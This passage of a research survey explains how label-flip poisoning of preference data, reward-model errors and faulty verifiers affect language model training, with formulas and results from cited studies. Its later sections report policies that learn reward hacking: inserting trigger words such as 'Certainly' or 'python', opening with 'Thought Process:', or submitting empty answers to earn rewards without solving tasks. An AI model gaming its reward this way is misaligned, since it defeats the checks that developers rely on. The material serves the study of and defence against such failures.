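A single rate describes label noise even less well when an attacker chooses which labels to flip. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, propose removing the K pairs whose flips would change the gradient most, where K is the highest number of flips the developer expects. For a linear policy, a correct label contributes to the gradient with weight 1 − p and a flipped one with weight p in the opposite direction, so a flip always changes the gradient by β times the difference between the two responses' features. The developer can therefore calculate this change before training, without knowing which labels are wrong.

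Yang and colleagues tested this on 160,000 pairs from SHP, with 30% of the labels flipped and a linear policy on features from a small, frozen text model. They measured the KL divergence, which reflects how much two probability distributions differ, between each policy and the one that DPO learns from clean labels. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest impact, the defence removed exactly those pairs and reduced the divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. The remaining 0.018 therefore comes only from training on 30% less data.

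A more realistic attacker chose flips that pushed the policy towards a particular target. Against this attack, the researchers combined the removal of pairs with a penalty that keeps the weights close to their starting values. The resulting policy's divergence from the one trained on clean labels was 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone, a 9% reduction. With fewer flips, discarding data and adding the penalty could do more harm than the attack. A low divergence doesn't guarantee good responses, because it measures only similarity to the clean-label policy.

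### Where the comparisons agree

All of these comparisons come from researchers who developed one of the competing losses, and they disagree on the winner. Chowdhury and colleagues ranked robust DPO first, and Wang and colleagues ranked their own loss first in most conditions. PLC-DPO beat conservative DPO, Dr. DPO and ROPO in its developers' tests, and Luo and colleagues' method then tied with it, averaging 54.1% compared with 54.0% over the three flip rates.

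Each team's tests of the other teams' methods are more informative than its tests of its own, because the researchers had no stake in how those methods performed. Robust DPO beat ordinary DPO in tests by Wang and colleagues and by Luo and colleagues. Conservative DPO was on average no better than ordinary DPO in either set of tests, and it usually did worse.

The language models in these tests had at most 8 billion parameters, and other models judged their responses. The added flips were random in every test, so the results provide little evidence about errors that share a cause.

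## What reward errors do to the policy trained on them

In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps writing new responses, and a reward model or verifier scores each one. If the scorer overrates a certain kind of response, the policy learns to write more of that kind, so training can make the errors more common. In a fixed dataset, by contrast, the number of wrong labels stays the same throughout training.

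### Overoptimization

Overoptimization occurs when a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its true quality falls. Suppose one response in 1,000 is poor but gets the highest score because of an error in the reward model. If a developer samples 10 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, they will keep one of these poor responses 1% of the time. With 1,000 samples this happens 63% of the time, and with 12,500 almost always. The reward model is equally accurate in all three cases, but choosing from more samples makes it more likely that the developer keeps a response it scored wrongly. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because each update makes high-scoring responses more likely.

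*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) studied overoptimisation with and without label noise. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model generated two responses to each instruction, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the better one. The researchers trained much smaller reward models on these labels, either unchanged or with 25% of them wrong. They then optimised against the small reward models, by choosing the best of up to 12,500 responses or by training with PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

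They also tested whether an ensemble of five reward models would help. All five had the same training data and differed only in the starting weights of their scoring layer and the order of the training pairs. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty that grew with the variance of the scores.

With best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average result for a single reward model. When labels were noisy, taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalising variance prevented overoptimization, but averaging the scores didn't, because one model's very high score can still raise the average. With PPO, a KL penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. When labels were noisy, a single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2 to prevent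 overoptimization, which significantly lowered the gold score. Ensembles that took the lowest score or penalised variance needed a KL penalty of only 0.01, which didn't notably lower it.

The larger gain with noisy labels suggests that the flips caused many errors that differed between reward models. Memorisation could produce such errors, since each model trained on the data five times. An ensemble can't remove an error that all its members learn from the data, such as a length bias in the labels. Coste and colleagues didn't test this kind of label noise.

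### How verifier errors weaken the signal

For math and programming tasks, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, which compares the final answer with a reference answer or runs the program on tests. Training this way is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward is usually 1 for a response that passes and 0 for one that fails. A false positive is a wrong response that passes, and a false negative is a correct response that fails. Researchers can add either kind of error to an accurate verifier at an exact rate.

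Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR, samples several responses to the same prompt and compares their rewards. The advantage of response i is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

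Suppose that errors occur at random, with a false-positive rate FPR and a false-negative rate FNR. A correct response earns an average reward of 1 − FNR, and a wrong one earns FPR. The difference between them is

J = 1 − FPR − FNR

A verifier that makes no errors has J = 1. Subtracting the group mean removes anything that raises all the rewards equally, so J measures how much of the reward difference between correct and wrong responses remains. If both error rates equal ε, J is 1 − 2ε, the same factor by which random label flips shrink the signal.

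Dividing by the standard deviation adds another effect that depends on the prompt's difficulty. If a share s of the responses is correct, the noisy rewards have a mean of q = FPR + Js and a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, the average advantages of correct and wrong responses differ by J/√(q(1 − q)). The table shows this gap for a verifier with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives (J = 0.7).

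| Correct responses | Share of rewards that go to wrong responses | Advantage gap without errors | Advantage gap with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| 10% | 53% | 3.33 | 1.86 |
| 2% | 86% | 7.14 | 2.20 |

The errors reduce the gap by 30% when half the responses are correct and by 69% when only 2% are. Hard prompts get so many wrong responses that even a low false-positive rate produces more false rewards than true ones.

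*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analysed a simplified version of this training and found that wrong ways of reasoning die out when J is positive and take over when it is negative. When J is zero, the reward favours neither right nor wrong reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that experiments on programming tasks agreed, but that false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. At J = 0.3, the policy scored 16.0 with mostly false negatives and 14.6 with mostly false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards may explain part of this difference. If 10% of responses are correct, error rates of 10% false positives and 60% false negatives give an advantage gap of 0.89, while swapping the two rates gives 0.62.

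With a KL penalty, random reward errors can permanently lower a policy's accuracy, rather than only delay learning as the simplified analysis predicts. The ideal policy weights each response by exp(r/β), as in the derivation of DPO. If errors reduce the average reward difference between correct and incorrect answers from 1 to J, the odds of a correct answer therefore grow by a factor of exp(J/β) instead of exp(1/β). With β = 0.5, a policy that starts at 20% accuracy would reach 65% with an accurate verifier and 36% with J = 0.4, however long it trains.

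### Flipping whole groups or single responses

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B to solve short Python problems from the MBPP collection. Each problem has three unit tests, and the reward was the share of them that the program passed. In the main experiment, they reversed all the test results for a group of 16 responses with a fixed probability. They measured accuracy on 90 other problems, using correct test results, and averaged two evaluations near the end of training.

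| Groups flipped | Runs | Mean score | Difference from no flips, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | – | – |
| 5% | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 | −4.3 to +2.7 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 | −107.3 to +0.3 |

The average loss stayed below 1 point up to 20% flips and was about 2 points at 30%, but the intervals in this range include losses of up to 4 points. They cover only the variation between training runs, not the choice of validation problems. The interval at 50% extends beyond any possible score because the four runs differed widely. The model scored 0.487 before training, so at 50% flips the average run ended below its starting point.

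Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage but not its size. When 20% of groups are flipped, the average advantage therefore points in the right direction and is 0.6 times the correct one. The researchers also redrew the flips each time a problem came up. At 48 problems per step, each of the 374 training problems came up about 33 times, so the errors had many chances to cancel. With 20% flips, a problem almost always had more correct results than reversed ones, while with 40% flips, reversed results would outnumber correct ones on about one problem in eight.

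Two features of the experiment make the results look better than they might elsewhere. The researchers never flipped the −0.25 penalty for responses without a properly marked block of code, so the policy could still learn to finish its answers in the right format, even with 50% noise. The flips were also random, which left the policy no pattern to exploit.

Reversing the results of individual responses or tests at a rate of 10% lowered the best scores of Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B by 3.0 to 4.6 points, while reversing whole groups at the same rate lowered them by about 1 point or less. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs, so the exact difference is uncertain.

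A likely reason is that single flips create differences in reward where none existed. If all 16 responses to a problem are correct, flipping the whole group gives them all a reward of 0, so every advantage is still zero. Flipping only one gives that response an advantage of −3.9 and the others +0.26, so training discourages a correct answer. With 10% single flips, at least one reward is flipped in 81% of all-correct groups, and all-correct groups become more common as the policy improves.

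Tolerance for random flips also varies between models. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues (2025), which Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on the MATH-500 benchmark when 40% of questions had reversed rewards, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although J was still 0.4.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge reached a best score of 0.871, close to the 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and fell to 0.652 by the end of training, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. This looks like overoptimization, but the study has only one run for each judge. Both judges accepted over 90% of the correct results, so the smaller judge's main problem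 wasn't that it rejected too many good programs.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

A wrong reference answer is a different kind of error because it stays the same each time the question comes up. Suppose the correct answer is 12 but the answer key says 15. Every correct response then fails, so the false-negative rate for that question is 100%. If 30% of the wrong responses say 15, the false-positive rate is 30% and J is −0.3. If no response says 15, all rewards are zero and the question has no effect. A wrong reference answer never gives a useful signal on its own question, and it gives a harmful one if the policy tends to make the same mistake.

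Some experiments found large gains from wrong rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards that did not depend on the response. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points with these rewards and by 29.1 points with correct ones. Shao and colleagues also trained the model with an answer key made up of its own wrong answers, and accuracy came within 5 points of that reached with correct answers.

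Random rewards have J = 0, so they can't have taught the model which answers were right. The gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer mathematics test, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. Researchers have proposed three explanations:

- GRPO limits how far one update can change the policy, and this limit may strengthen habits that the model already has, such as solving problems in the style of computer code.
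- The model may have seen the test questions in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.
- Strong models may improve even when the reward contains no information, since some models outside the Qwen family also gained.

The studies behind these explanations used different prompts, settings and models, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

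Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 answers by hand from a key of supposedly wrong answers and found that 8 were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. They used GPT-5 Pro to list all valid answers to each question, then used a checking program and a GPT-5 judge to find and remove matches, which made up 16.4% of the data. They found no errors in a final sample of 100 of the judge's decisions.

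Qwen2.5-Math-7B was then retrained on the 12,769 remaining questions, all of which had wrong reference answers. Compared with training on correct answers, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another mathematics competition. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. Limiting the training set to wrong answers therefore widened the gap to correct training on MATH-500 from about 5 points to 9.

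The title calls noisy data "destructive", which fits some of the results better than others. The model trained only on wrong answers still gave more correct first answers than the base model, probably because it had learned the expected format. But when both models could make several attempts at each question, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the base model. When the reference answers were random whole numbers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the base model's. Lower noise rates did much less damage. Making 10% of the reference answers wrong lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on average, which suggests that the correct answers to other questions outweighed most of the errors.

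To test natural errors, Zhu and Kang used BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries in the language SQL. They checked 600 examples by hand and corrected 372 (62%). Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5 to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. The loss is modest for such a high error rate. The study doesn't show why, but training on a flawed query may still reward some of the right steps.

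### Correcting the reward

If a developer knows the verifier's error rates, a correction like the ones for class labels and preferences can restore the average reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose a backward correction, which replaces each recorded reward r with

(r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

If a verifier has 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, the correction changes a recorded reward of 1 to 1.29 and a recorded 0 to −0.14. Correct responses then average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 1 and wrong ones average 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 ≈ 0, as they would with an accurate verifier.

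GRPO would cancel this correction if the developer applied it to the rewards. The correction subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another, and GRPO removes both changes when it calculates the advantages. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values in place of the advantages. Even then, the correction mostly just makes the average update larger, because lowering all rewards equally favours no response over another. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) describe it as effectively a change in the learning rate.

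The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It gives accepted responses a weight of FNR and rejected ones a weight of FNR − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for correct responses and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7 for wrong ones. Training therefore makes wrong responses less likely, and correct ones become more likely because the probabilities must add up to 1. To estimate the false-negative rate during training, the researchers had a small language model recheck a random sample of the responses the verifier had rejected.

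With a real rule-based verifier, the forward correction raised average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points across four models. Rechecking the rejected responses without the correction lowered the average for three of the four models. Using the small language model as the only judge was worse than using the rule-based verifier for every model.

The gains were much larger with artificial errors that depended on the format of the answer. The verifier rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and accepted 20% of wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B started at 20.3% accuracy. Training on these rewards lowered its accuracy to 17.6% without correction and raised it to 31.9% with the forward correction. J was positive for every format, so the simplified theory would have predicted slow learning, not a decline. The corrected runs also bypassed GRPO's usual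 calculation of advantages, which may account for some of the improvement.

With the backward correction, underestimating the error rates was safer than overestimating them, as with class labels. The forward correction was much less sensitive to the estimate.

Neither correction can fix wrong reference answers. Zhu and Kang tested five methods, including the forward correction, with 50% of the reference answers wrong. All five performed about as well as ordinary GRPO and scored more than 3 points lower on MATH-500 than GRPO with correct answers. An average error rate doesn't describe any individual question in such a dataset, because correct responses always pass on half of the questions and always fail on the other half.

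### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The most harmful errors are false positives that the policy can cause by changing how it writes. Egashira and colleagues studied them with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, whose answers a program can always check. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, which solved about 20% of the sums before training and about 90% after training with an accurate verifier. They then added different errors to the verifier.

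| Error added to the verifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Random errors at moderate rates | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Rejects all answers in English | Much slower learning |
| Accepts answers that are close to correct | Accuracy stops rising too early |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops rising too early |
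| Accepts any response containing "python" | Accuracy falls almost to zero |

The policies learned to avoid the false negatives. When the verifier rejected English, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive words that confused the language detector. After that, they could earn rewards only for correct answers, so they kept learning arithmetic.

Policies trained with the false positives learned to earn the reward without solving the sum. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error, compared with 85.6% with an accurate verifier. The 0.6% and 85.6% figures come from separate training runs, so they don't show a model reaching 85.6% and then losing the ability.

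The two words had different effects because they appeared in different kinds of responses. Responses that began with "Certainly" went on to solve the sum step by step, usually correctly. Responses that mentioned Python contained a program followed by an invented output, and one gave −33.054 for the sum above instead of 79.637. A response with the word always earns a reward of 1, while one without it earns 1 only if it is correct, so training makes the word more common until almost every response contains it. The rewards in a group are then all equal, so learning stops, and the policy ends up about as accurate as its responses with that word.

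Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that an accurate verifier would assign to responses containing the trigger. They repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, while common phrases with a positive one usually made accuracy level off early. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them, because ordinary correct responses received higher rewards.

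The verifier's initial error rate doesn't predict these outcomes. If 5% of wrong responses contain the trigger when training starts, the false-positive rate is 5% and J is 0.95, which would be almost harmless if the errors were random. Once every response contains the trigger, the false-positive rate is 100% and J is 0. A lower initial error rate can even lead to lower final accuracy. This happened when the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer instead of both, although it accepted fewer wrong answers at first. The researchers suggest that the one-sided error taught the policy to guess consistently too high or too low.

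Policies also learn to exploit such errors in real verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that accepted responses with a typical opening phrase, after which 94% of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on math problems collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers. By contrast, incomplete unit tests for MBPP let some wrong programs pass, but the policy didn't learn to write more of them. The incomplete tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2 points.

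In their review, Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the apparent contradictions between studies to whether the policy can exploit the reward errors. The random flips in Plesner and colleagues' experiments gave the policy nothing to exploit, while Zhu and Kang took their wrong reference answers from the model itself, which rewarded mistakes it already tended to make. The evidence is still narrow, since 44 of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi also found no test of the backward or forward correction against an error that the policy could learn to trigger.

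Occasional use of an accurate verifier can limit the damage. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using one on every tenth step was enough to keep accuracy rising in the cases where it had levelled off, but preventing the collapse required one on every second step. In most cases the policy kept writing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.
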